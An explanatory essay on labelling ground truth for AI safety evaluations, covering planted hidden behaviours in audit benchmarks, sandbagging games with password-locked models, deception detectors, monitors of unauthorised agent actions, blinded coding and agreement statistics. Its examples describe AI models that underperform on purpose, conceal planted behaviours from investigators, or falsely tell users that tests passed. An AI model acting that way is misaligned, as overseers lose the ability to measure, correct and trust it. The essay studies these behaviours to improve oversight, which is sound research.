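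The great advantage of planting hidden behaviours in models is that testers can count how often an investigator misses them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. A language model acting as the investigator questioned each one and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could use only ordinary chat.

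When the investigator could also read transcripts from Petri, its success rate fell slightly to 30.9%. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues could measure these changes only because they knew the correct answers. They attribute Petri's limits to its default seeds, which mostly describe high-stakes opportunities for sabotage.

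Planting a behaviour still requires some judgment, because someone must check that the model exhibits it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 scenarios on every model and had a language model score the responses for the planted behaviour. Another language-model classifier decided whether any of the investigator's ten guesses was right. Both tasks are easier than finding an unknown behaviour, but an error in either would affect the results.

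### A blind search for models that underperform

Researchers can also use planted truth to test human investigators. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, participants searched a language model for an objective that its trainers had hidden. That game inspired *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means concealing one's real ability during a test.

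A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which performed worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign decoys, which could have odd but harmless habits such as switching languages. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the models had been trained. Its members could read transcripts, try different prompts, inspect the models' internal activity and compare the models with a weaker one they knew to be benign. They had 160 person-hours, then another 80 in a second phase, when they could also train the models on up to 16 worked examples.

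The password made the labels checkable. A sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task, which showed that it had the ability. A benign model could score no more than five points below the model it came from.

In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagger and accused all three benign models. In the second phase, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing every model. The benign models served as decoys, which Marks and colleagues had not used. They make the result much more informative, because in a game with only sandbaggers, a team that accused every model would have got a perfect score.

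Taylor and colleagues caution that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often such methods fail. The game shows that competent people with considerable access can fail when an opponent has prepared the models to mislead them, but it provides little evidence about how they would do with models that had not been prepared this way.

### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

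The red team directly trained its models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that developed sandbagging for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because it might write those reasons down, or harder, because it might adapt to the investigation. Their game could not show which is true.

Researchers have direct evidence that planting a behaviour in a model leaves clues. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the models they were made from. An automated investigator could often use the differences to work out the purpose of the extra training, even when the models were processing unrelated text. A detector could therefore pass a planted test by recognising signs of the planting, which would probably be much weaker after ordinary training on large and varied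 data. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

*AuditBench* shows that an investigator's success depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The best tool, which had a second model write many openings for the target to continue, raised the investigator's overall success rate to 58%. The rate was over 80% on models that had learned a behaviour from fictional documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues considered it unrealistic that many models readily confessed to their planted behaviour when asked, so they added this training.

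*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites similar evidence that results from these models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes checking whether a planted model's internal activity looks natural. This would help to exclude the crudest planted behaviours, but researchers need natural examples to confirm that a planted behaviour resembles a natural one, and if they had enough of those, they would have less need to plant any. Meanwhile, a tool's makers can plant the same behaviour in several ways and report the score for each. A large spread would be a sign that the tool may not work on natural cases.

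### Later events

If investigators later confirm a breach, it was real regardless of what the coders thought of the transcript. Later events are therefore good evidence that a tool missed something, but they are a poor source of labels for everything else.

Suppose security staff confirm that 20 of the 200 unauthorised actions caused breaches, and that the invented monitor had flagged 16 of those 20. Sensitivity is still 80%. But if the testers count every other transcript as clean, precision falls from 45% to 4.5% (16 / 356), because 144 correct flags now count as false alarms. Those 144 actions either did no damage or did damage that nobody discovered.

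Even the 80% could easily be wrong. If staff find breaches mainly by following up the monitor's flags, they will rarely hear about the ones it missed, and its sensitivity will seem close to 100%. A useful warning can also prevent the event that would have proved it right. When a sepsis alarm leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the record may look the same as it would after a false alarm. Later events are better suited to judging forecasts than to judging whether an agent broke a rule, because forecasts are claims about outcomes.

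### Deception

Suppose a coding agent tells its user that all the tests passed, but the log shows that two failed. A reader can tell from the log that the statement is false. To label it deception, the reader must also know that the agent was trying to mislead the user, rather than misreading the log or repeating a stock phrase.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to test a deception detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, defined as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The correct label therefore depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and with present models the evidence often fits more than one interpretation of them.

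One difficulty is telling strategic deception from a learned response. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may intend to fool its owner or may merely have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The answers are misleading, but the model is probably just doing what it was trained to do, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

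Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false statement is deceptive. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty in language models, casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the president whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that there had been one, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to a president, and an actor who says false things on stage is not deceiving the audience. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, though they acknowledge that asking may have raised the suspicion.

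A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it kept saying so even when they invited it to stop role-playing. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude the original prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false statement was sincere. Testers who had asked Gemini its name in an ordinary conversation and assumed the belief carried over would have labelled the statement a lie.

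Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Testers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, a broader category than deception, but they would still have to establish what it knows. They could plant a false belief by training, but they must check that the model holds it. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose the easiest way of checking. They could study deception in real use, where a misleading statement has more possible explanations. Or they could hope that detectors built on simple lies also work on strategic ones, but they can't confirm this without examples of strategic lies.

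The chain of thought offers better evidence. If a model writes that it will mislead the user and then does so, the label is rarely in doubt. But testers who rely only on written intentions will label all unwritten deception as honest, so they can't tell whether a detector picks up deception or only words about deception. If OpenAI labelled its internal dataset for the GPT-5 monitor this way, the 84% recall it reported applies only to deception that the model spelled out.

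### Replies to the argument about deception

Smith and colleagues supply part of an answer. They hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour, so testers can vary the situation and watch what the system does, without having to find the belief inside the model. If the coding agent reports the failed tests truthfully whenever the user is about to open the log, and hides them only when the user can't check, the hiding is less likely to be a reflex. This method is slow because each label may need its own small experiment, and every change to the prompt may also change what the model believes. But it can strengthen the evidence for a label that a single transcript leaves uncertain.

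Another reply is that the chain of thought is a good enough source of labels for now. Smith and colleagues accept these labels as sound for the models of late 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing out their reasoning. That argument weakens as models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so testers would have to recheck it for each new generation.

Agents provide evidence that chatbots don't, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If an agent deletes a file and immediately says it left the file untouched, the false statement is harder to dismiss as storytelling. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases but warn that many will turn out to be trained habits.

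For many purposes, a developer could ignore intention and label what readers can observe, such as "told the user that the tests had passed when the log shows a failure". A tool that reliably catches this is useful whatever the model intended. But it would miss a model that misleads with carefully chosen true statements, and its makers should not advertise it as a detector of deceptive intent. The argument of Smith and colleagues is convincing against benchmarks that infer intention from a single false answer. It is much weaker against tools advertised only as finding false statements, and it still allows stronger labels when written reasoning, contradictory actions and controlled variations all support the same conclusion.

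### "Adequate oversight"

Governance labels similarly imply more than a coder can see. A company's policy may state that a named manager can halt a model's release. A coder can check that the policy includes this statement, but the label "adequate oversight" also implies that the arrangement works and is enough.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which lack the context needed to interpret the instruction, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept. Judging whether a policy provides "adequate oversight" can be both. More information will help a coder who doesn't know whether the policy covers an office chatbot or an agent with access to customers' accounts, but information about the company won't determine the correct label if the codebook doesn't specify how much review is enough.

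A panel of experts can show how informed people interpret "adequate oversight", but their standards may drift. After reading twenty weak policies, they may start to see a modest one as adequate. Testers could also write fictional policies with a provision missing to check whether a tool notices the omission. This would not show that the provision makes oversight adequate, because the testers decided that when they wrote the answer key. Later events are also limited evidence. A serious accident shows only that oversight failed once, and a year without accidents may reflect good oversight, good luck or a product that few people used.

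Unlike a model's intentions, a company's oversight leaves records that an auditor with access can inspect. The auditor can find out how many flagged transcripts the manager read last quarter and whether the manager has ever stopped a release. With the company's consent, the auditor could also plant a violation in the review queue and see whether anyone catches it. If a codebook lists these facts as separate items, coders' answers can be right or wrong. Whoever publishes the scores can then state how many transcripts must be reviewed, or how many violations caught, for the oversight to count as adequate.

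## Blinded coding

Blinded coding keeps coders from seeing information that could sway their decisions, such as a monitor's flag or a colleague's answer, until they have chosen a label. Most labels, such as whether an agent went beyond vague instructions, are more open to the influence of expectations than a count of the releases a manager has stopped. Independent teams need blinding too, because a team with nothing to gain from the monitor's success can still copy its labels.

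### What to hide, and from whom

Everyone who helps to set the reference standard should work without seeing the tool's labels. Coders who see them tend to anchor, starting from the suggested answer and not moving far enough from it. This error favours the tool. Suppose coders see the invented monitor's labels for all 10,000 transcripts and accept a quarter of the wrong ones. They would overlook 10 of the 40 unauthorised actions that the monitor missed and confirm 49 of its 196 false alarms. These 59 changed labels, 0.6% of the total, would raise the monitor's measured sensitivity from 80% to 87% and its measured precision from 45% to 59%.

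Coders shouldn't see one another's labels, because copied mistakes survive a majority vote. If the first of three coders mislabels 10% of transcripts and the other two copy those labels, the majority will be wrong on the same 10%, and the team will report perfect agreement. An adjudicator who settles disagreements has to know that two coders differed, but doesn't need to know who gave which label or which label matches the tool's.

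Hiding the name of the model or company keeps coders from using its reputation to fill gaps in the evidence. A coder who thinks well of a company may score "we review high-risk outputs" as a firm commitment, but dismiss the same sentence from a company with a poor record.

Coders should also not know the hypothesis, or which side of a comparison each item belongs to. If a developer has trained a new model not to deceive, coders who can tell its transcripts from the old model's may give the new one the benefit of the doubt. Medical researchers call this observer bias. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* explains that it can be unconscious and often favours the new treatment.

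Finally, coders judging what came before an outcome should not know the outcome. After a security breach, a vague clause in the company's policy can look like an obvious warning. If coders who know about the breach mark the policy as weak, a tool that predicts breaches from weak policies will seem to work because knowledge of the breach influenced the labels. Forecasts made before the event avoid this problem because the outcome is not yet known.

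People who don't label transcripts can also introduce bias. Whoever removes vague or unreadable transcripts from the test should do so before learning which ones the monitor got wrong.

### A protocol

A team testing the monitor could work in this order:

1. Freeze the codebook. Once the practice batch is done, the coders save a dated version.
2. Draw the sample. Someone who will not code picks transcripts at random from those the monitor flagged and those it did not, then shuffles them together. A pile containing only flagged transcripts would reveal the tool's label for every one. The coders shouldn't know the proportions, because they might try to match them.
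3. Strip identifying cues. The same person removes the monitor's comments and severity scores, the names of models and companies, and any file names or dates that show which side of a comparison a transcript belongs to. Anything the codebook relies on, such as the user's instructions, has to stay.
4. Code separately. Each coder works through the transcripts in a different random order and quotes the passage that decided each label.
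5. Lock the labels. The coders send their labels to someone outside the coding team, who keeps a copy that nobody can edit.
6. Compute agreement from the locked labels. If the coders talk first, the figure will partly measure how persuasive they are.
7. Discuss. The coders now see one another's labels and the tool's. Any revised label goes in a new column, so that readers can still see the original.

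Step 3 can fail unnoticed, so after locking the labels, the team can ask coders to guess what it hid from them. If two models supplied equal numbers of transcripts and the coders name the right model 80% of the time, the blinding did not work.

### Evidence from medical trials

Doctors who run trials often must judge whether a wound has healed or a patient's chest pain has eased. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 randomised trials with 4,391 patients in which some assessors knew who had received the new treatment and others did not. Both groups of assessors judged the same outcome in largely the same patients, so differences between trials could not explain any gap between their judgements.

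For each trial, the review calculated two odds ratios for treatment failure (the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group), one from the blinded assessors' labels and one from the unblinded assessors' labels. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one, which exaggerates the benefit by 36%. If blinded assessors produced an odds ratio of 0.50, for example, unblinded assessors would typically have produced 0.32. The 95% confidence interval for the average ran from 0.43 to 0.96, so the true average exaggeration could be much larger or close to zero.

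Unblinded assessors were more lenient than blinded ones, especially towards the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls. The rate of agreement between the two kinds of assessor did little to reveal this bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, they agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and across all the trials, relabelling a median of 3% of patients would have removed the distortion. Many disagreements cancel out, but a few in the same direction can change the result. The reviewers also guarded against their own expectations by judging each trial's weaknesses from copies of its report in which a colleague had blanked out the comparison between assessors.

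Eight years later, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect on average. The study, known as MetaBLIND, compared trials with blinded assessors to trials on the same question without them. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). Hróbjartsson co-authored both studies, so this is not a dispute between rival groups.

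The interval is compatible with an average exaggeration of 14% but hardly with one of 36%, so a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the conflict. A better explanation may be that unblinded trials differ from blinded ones in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that unblinded trials may admit a wider range of patients and control the treatment less strictly, which would make the treatment look less effective and could hide any exaggeration by the assessors. Some assessors in "blinded" trials may also have worked out who received which treatment.

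The comparisons within trials avoid most of these problems, but trials with both kinds of assessor are rare and may be atypical, since a team might add a second assessor because it already suspects bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of both kinds of evidence, rates the evidence from comparisons between trials as low in certainty and the evidence from comparisons within trials as moderate. In both, it finds that unblinded assessment tends to overstate benefits.

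The comparisons within trials are the closer match for AI coding, because two coders reading one transcript resemble two assessors examining one patient. They suggest that unblinded coders would probably distort a comparison between models. The 36% figure is not a good estimate for AI coding, though, because most of the 21 trials tested surgery or other procedures and their results varied enormously. Evaluators don't need a precise figure to justify blinding, because hiding a column in a spreadsheet takes almost no effort. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no method of analysis can reliably correct for the bias once it is in the data.

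### Coders who see a model's answer first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on whether annotators anchor on labels suggested by a language model. The 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on two datasets of subjective questions. Some saw the suggested labels, and others worked without them.

The model's suggestions did not make annotators faster, but made them more confident. Annotators adopted many of the suggestions, and the overall mix of their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers graded the models against these labels, F1 scores (which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) were much higher than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. The largest rise reported for a single label was 0.56.

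*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* warns that evaluators may unknowingly test a model against labels it has influenced, as more organisations have a model label their data and ask a person to approve the results. These assisted labels can't show how good the model is, because a mistake the model corrected and a mistake the person copied from it both count as agreement. This is true even if the labels changed because the model was right, which is hard to rule out on subjective questions. The suggestions may also have corrected some careless answers.

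A team can use a model's help and still record unaided judgments by having annotators label first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what people's words reveal about them in several languages, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own. The model's labels sometimes included clues the annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which was a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

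An expert then reviewed a subset chosen for disagreements between person and model, and the expert's decisions became the reference labels. When the only labels are yes and no, correcting the person's label on a disputed item always means adopting the model's. The review can therefore raise the model's measured accuracy but never lower it, and like any adjudication, it misses mistakes that person and model share. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials with a similar arrangement, in which a blinded committee reviewed the judgments of unblinded clinicians. A fairer review would also include a random sample of items on which person and model agreed, and the expert would not know which label was the model's.

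### Two blind second codings

Many studies have one main coder and ask another person to label a sample blind. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) did this in a study of how 20 Australian universities regulate students' use of generative AI. It checked 15 invented cases against each university's published documents. In one case, a student submits a paragraph drafted by AI and says so. Each of the 300 combinations of university and case was coded as clearly permitted, permitted with conditions, a potential policy breach, clearly prohibited or indeterminate.

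The second coder labelled 75 of the 300, covering every university and every case, without seeing the main labels, the reasons for them or the confidence ratings. The two coders agreed on 43 of the 75 (57.3%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.395. They agreed on 88% for the narrower question of whether the student had met the disclosure rules.

Of the 32 disagreements, 11 concerned rows that the main coding called a potential breach and the second coder called clearly prohibited. Another ten concerned rows that the main coding called indeterminate and the second coder called permitted with conditions. Poudyal takes this as a reason for caution near the boundaries between categories, but does not think it undermines the dataset's basic structure.

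That may be too generous. The second coder used "permitted with conditions" on ten more of the 75 rows than the main coding did. In the full dataset, the label appears on only 27 rows, or 9%. If the sample was typical, the main coding applied the label to about seven of the 75 rows and the second coder applied it to about 17. The share of cases in which universities allow AI use on some terms would then be 9% under the main coding and about 23% under the second coder's.

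An AI agent's suggestions may also have anchored the main coding. The agent, Claude Code, gathered evidence and organised preliminary labels. Poudyal made the final decisions and personally checked 201 rows selected for review by a set of rules. The workflow did not record which labels changed, so nobody can tell how much the agent's suggestions influenced the final ones. Some disagreements may come from anchoring, and others from unclear policies or an unclear codebook. Poudyal recommends comparing AI-assisted coding with fully human coding.

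The disagreements were handled well. Poudyal examined each one after the labels were revealed but did not change the main dataset, because correcting only a quarter of it would have mixed two standards. Both coders' original labels remain available to readers.

*Evaluation Blindness* reports that an engineer matched its author's coding on all 20 incidents. The engineer also worked blind, using only the class definitions and a description of each incident. If two coders agree on a share *p* of incidents in the long run, their chance of agreeing on 20 in a row is *p*^20, which is about 12% when *p* is 90% and 5% when *p* is 86%. The perfect score is therefore good evidence against a long-run agreement rate of 70%, but it can't distinguish 90% from 99%.

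The result is even weaker evidence about any single class. The 20 incidents covered five classes, about four incidents each. Two coders who agreed on only 47% of the incidents in a class would still agree on all four in a sample about one time in 20. The sample included nothing from the sixth class, operational failures, because the author had found no suitable public examples.

Chance still doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, since long-run agreement in the Australian one is between 46% and 68% by the usual approximation. The tasks were very different. The second coder in Australia had to decide how firmly a university's documents ruled something out, while the engineer read a description of each incident. In the Waymo case, both coders went by the cause stated in the record.

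The descriptions may have given away other answers too. Using only titles and descriptions, a simple keyword program picked the author's class for 49 of the 50 incidents in the full dataset, though the author had developed the program on these same incidents. If the author wrote the descriptions with the classes in mind, hiding the labels would have done little to blind the coding. The engineer also wrote one of the papers that *Evaluation Blindness* builds on, which *Evaluation Blindness* discloses. Poudyal's weaker result is more useful for deciding how to use the labels because it identifies which ones to doubt.

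### When coders recognise what they are coding

The material being coded sometimes reveals what coders are not supposed to know. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which supposedly blinded assessors could see the new treatment's ceramic material on X-rays. A transcript that contains the model's name also unblinds coders, although a program can delete the name. Company policies are harder to disguise, because anyone who follows the field will connect the phrase "responsible scaling" with Anthropic.

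The Australian study used 20 universities' own documents as its evidence, and Poudyal works at one of them, Charles Darwin University. That university had no indeterminate cases in the main coding, but neither did three others, so this isn't evidence of favouritism. Still, a reader can't rule out favouritism from the labels alone.

Coders also know the outcome of famous incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* discusses the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose errors led to more than 700 wrongful prosecutions. A coder who has heard of the scandal can't set that knowledge aside. A language model used as a coder has the same problem if its training data included the news coverage. Using incidents that happened after the model was trained avoids this, if the model can't search the web.

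When names have to stay in the text, a team can still hide the tool's labels, the other coders' labels and the hypothesis. It can also split policies into single provisions and shuffle them across companies, which makes each one harder to recognise. Splitting removes context, though, and a definition in one clause may change the meaning of another. Coders can mark the items they recognised so the team can compare those labels with the rest. A difference would suggest bias but not prove it, because coders who recognise a company may also know more about it.

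A more direct test is to take provisions from little-known policies and show each one to half the coders under one company's name and to the other half under another's. The text is identical, so a consistent difference between the two groups' scores must come from the name. The team can't do this with a policy that everyone recognises, but it can measure how strongly its coders react to a company's name and publish the result beside the scores it could not blind.

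## Measuring agreement between coders

Once coders have locked their labels, the team can measure how often they agree. Percent agreement is the share of items to which two coders gave the same label. It is easy to calculate, but it can be high even when the labels are unrelated. If two coders each mark a random 2% of transcripts as violations, they will agree on about 96% of transcripts, nearly all of which neither coder marked.

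### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a statistic that allows for this. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement two coders reached with the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is percent agreement written as a proportion. Expected agreement is the proportion the coders would reach by chance if each used every label as often as they actually did but ignored the transcripts. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

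The formula works for a tool and a reference standard as well as for two people. The invented monitor's labels match the reference standard on 9,764 of the 10,000 transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.9764. The monitor flags 3.56% of transcripts, and 2% of all transcripts are true cases. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "unauthorised" for 0.07% of transcripts (0.0356 × 0.02) and both would be "authorised" for 94.51% (0.9644 × 0.98). Expected agreement is therefore 0.9458, and kappa is (0.9764 − 0.9458) / (1 − 0.9458), or 0.56.

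For the program that flags nothing, observed and expected agreement are both 98%, so kappa is 0. This is a clear improvement on accuracy, which ranked the program above the monitor. But kappa doesn't depend on which set of labels is correct. The monitor's kappa would still be 0.56 if the monitor were right about every transcript and all the errors were in the reference standard.

### The effect of rare cases

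Kappa depends heavily on how common the cases are, which here are transcripts containing an unauthorised action. On a test set in which half the transcripts are cases, the monitor's observed agreement falls to 0.89 because there are many more cases for it to miss. But expected agreement falls much further, to 0.50, so kappa rises to 0.78. With 5 cases in every 10,000 transcripts, kappa would be 0.04.

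How testers draw their sample has a similar effect. If they took 200 transcripts that the monitor flagged and 200 that it didn't, kappa would be about 0.45, unless they weighted the results to match the full 10,000.

This prevalence effect is partly informative, because the monitor's precision also falls when violations are rare, and kappa reflects that. But kappa depends on both the coders and the set of transcripts, so comparing two monitors by their kappas is misleading if one test set had many more violations than the other.

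The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the two coders mark as cases. Gwet reasoned that coders guess only on difficult items, so chance agreement should be low when almost every item gets the same label. For the monitor at 2% prevalence, q is 2.78% and expected agreement is 5.4%.

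| | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, 2% prevalence | 97.6% | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Monitor, 50% prevalence | 89.0% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Program that flags nothing, 2% prevalence | 98.0% | 0 | 0.98 |

AC1 does not drop sharply as kappa does, but it gives the useless program a slightly higher score than the monitor (0.980 against 0.975). It is therefore a poor choice for measuring whether coders can recognise rare violations.

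Positive agreement is more useful for that purpose. It is the share of all "unauthorised" labels, from either coder, that the other coder matched. The monitor and the reference standard gave 556 such labels in total, and 320 of them were matched, so positive agreement is 58%. For the program that flags nothing, it is 0%. Better still, researchers can publish the full two-by-two table so that readers can calculate any of these figures.

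### Choosing a statistic

Cohen's kappa is for two coders who both label every item, and it counts all disagreements as equally serious. Many studies have more coders, missing labels or a scale with an order to it. Caban sets out rules for choosing a statistic, which in simplified form are:

| Coders and labels | Statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two coders, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two coders, ordered categories | Weighted kappa |
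| The same two coders, numerical scores | Intraclass correlation |
| Three or more coders per item, always the same number, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more coders, ordered categories or numerical scores | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Missing labels, or a number of coders that varies between items | Krippendorff's alpha |

Fleiss' kappa takes the share of coder pairs that agreed on each item and averages it over all items. It calculates the agreement expected by chance from all coders' pooled labels, so different people can label different items.

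Weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement more the further apart the two labels are. Suppose two coders rate 100 transcripts for severity from 0 to 4, and each uses every rating 20 times. They agree on 60 transcripts, so ordinary kappa is 0.50. With a penalty proportional to the distance, weighted kappa is 0.75 if all 40 disagreements are one step apart, such as a 3 against a 4, and 0 if all 40 are a 0 against a 4. Ordinary kappa is 0.50 in both cases, even though the coders in the second never agree on which transcripts are most serious.

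Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle categories, rankings and numbers because the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between labels. With unordered categories and no missing labels, alpha is almost equal to Fleiss' kappa.

The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items, rather than between coders or from random error. One version measures absolute agreement, so unlike the rank correlation that the Bloom team reported, it falls if one coder always scores higher than the other.

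### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often describe a kappa with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels usually come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary and offered them to help discuss an example in which two neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis.

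Klaus Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as news reports. He sets the minimum alpha at 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. These minimums are also conventions about how cautious to be. Some researchers use neither scale. Caban found an audit of annotation practices that reported its own alpha of 0.585 as "decent", which is below both minimums.

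Caban would require a kappa of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when a score helps decide whether a model can be released or complies with the law. It is sensible to ask for more when more is at stake, but meeting a threshold does not establish that labels are fit for a particular use, because very different errors can produce the same kappa. The invented monitor, with a kappa of 0.56, catches 160 of the 200 unauthorised actions and raises 196 false alarms. Another monitor that caught 80 and raised 2 false alarms would have the same kappa. A company worried about missed violations should prefer the first, while one with a single part-time reviewer might prefer the second.

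Some disagreements also matter far more than others. In the self-harm case studied by Mengesha and colleagues, the language model found 12 incidents in 2025 that fully matched the question, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 were individual cases, so nearly all the harms must have come from the other six. Two coders could agree on 11 of the 12 incidents and still differ by thousands of harms. That difference would probably not change the final label of Mitigating, because the count only sets a lower limit for an estimate of 4 million.

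### A survey of agent evaluations

Caban examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating AI agents and reports that 26 (47%) gave no chance-corrected statistic. His table lists five more that gave only percent agreement, so the total without a chance correction seems to be 31. One of the five reported 95.9% agreement on whether web agents had completed their tasks. Readers can't judge that figure without knowing how often the agents succeeded.

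A paper can have good reason to leave out the statistic. Five of the 55 papers did no rating of their own. Others graded agents with fixed programs, such as software tests, which always give the same result for the same output. Caban accepts that reliability is undefined for these programs because there is no second rater. The programs can still be wrong, as he shows with a check for the word "Paris" that would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

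The 47% also depends on which papers Caban chose, so it is not an estimate for the whole field. Caban chose papers from nine categories to cover the main kinds of mistake. One category was benchmarks that used agreement statistics correctly, and another was benchmarks that did not.

He also judged that 44 of the 55 papers (80%) used an unsuitable statistic, reported a statistic incompletely or reported none. To check his coding, he had three language models from different companies code all 55 papers without seeing his labels. Across the four coders, alpha was 0.834 for identifying which statistic a paper reported, but only 0.549 for deciding whether the paper had misused it. The rates of misuse the coders found ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

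An alpha of 0.549 falls short of the 0.67 that Caban would require for exploratory work. Percent agreement would look higher, at about 83% for any two coders if they found misuse in about three-quarters of the papers. Whether a statistic was suitable was understandably harder to agree on than which one was used, since a paper usually names its statistic but experts can differ on its suitability. For example, Caban counts an average of pairwise kappas as a mismatch when all the coders rated the same items, while some statisticians accept it for a fixed panel.

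Caban handles this well by basing his argument on the 26 papers and giving the 80% with its range. One weakness of the check, though, is that between 8% and 10% of the models' supporting quotations did not appear in the papers they were coding.

### Two company scorecards

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what the companies disclose. Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 items. They agreed on 89.4%, up from about 85% in the two earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion.

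Wan and colleagues did not report kappa, but it can be estimated from the scores. Companies' final scores averaged 40.69 out of 100. Scores had risen by an average of 9.71 points after companies responded to their initial results, so the initial average was about 31. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, they would agree 57% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.75. Using the final average instead gives 0.78. The estimate assumes that the two scorers were equally generous, but kappa would change by less than 0.01 even if the same scorer had been more generous in all 138 disagreements.

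These figures are good, but they cover all companies together. xAI ended with 14 points, and if the scorers agreed on 89.4% of its indicators, kappa for xAI alone would be about 0.56. IBM ended with 95 points, at which chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. Readers interested in one company would need the agreement figures for that company.

The scorers also worked from the same documents, so they could agree that a company had disclosed nothing when both had missed something. For six companies, the team compared its own document search with an AI agent's, which found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company. When companies saw their initial scores, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Some of this information was new, so it doesn't show that the scorers had made that many mistakes. But scores rose by nearly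 10 points as a result, which is about as large as the disagreement between scorers, and the agreement rate doesn't measure this kind of change.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments that companies made to the US government into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, for 480 scores in total. Two authors agreed on 363 of the scores (75.6%), which the paper calls "substantial agreement".

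The average final score was 53.3%. If both authors awarded points at that rate, they would agree by chance about 50% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.51. That is "moderate" on the Landis–Koch scale, where "substantial" starts at 0.61. To reach the substantial band, they would have needed to agree on about 81% of the scores. Their initial averages may have differed from the final one, but other plausible rates also give a kappa of about 0.5.

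Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording. One indicator, for instance, is whether a company "protects children", which could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. The researchers also developed their scoring criteria while scoring and finding disagreements, so some initial scores may have followed different rules.

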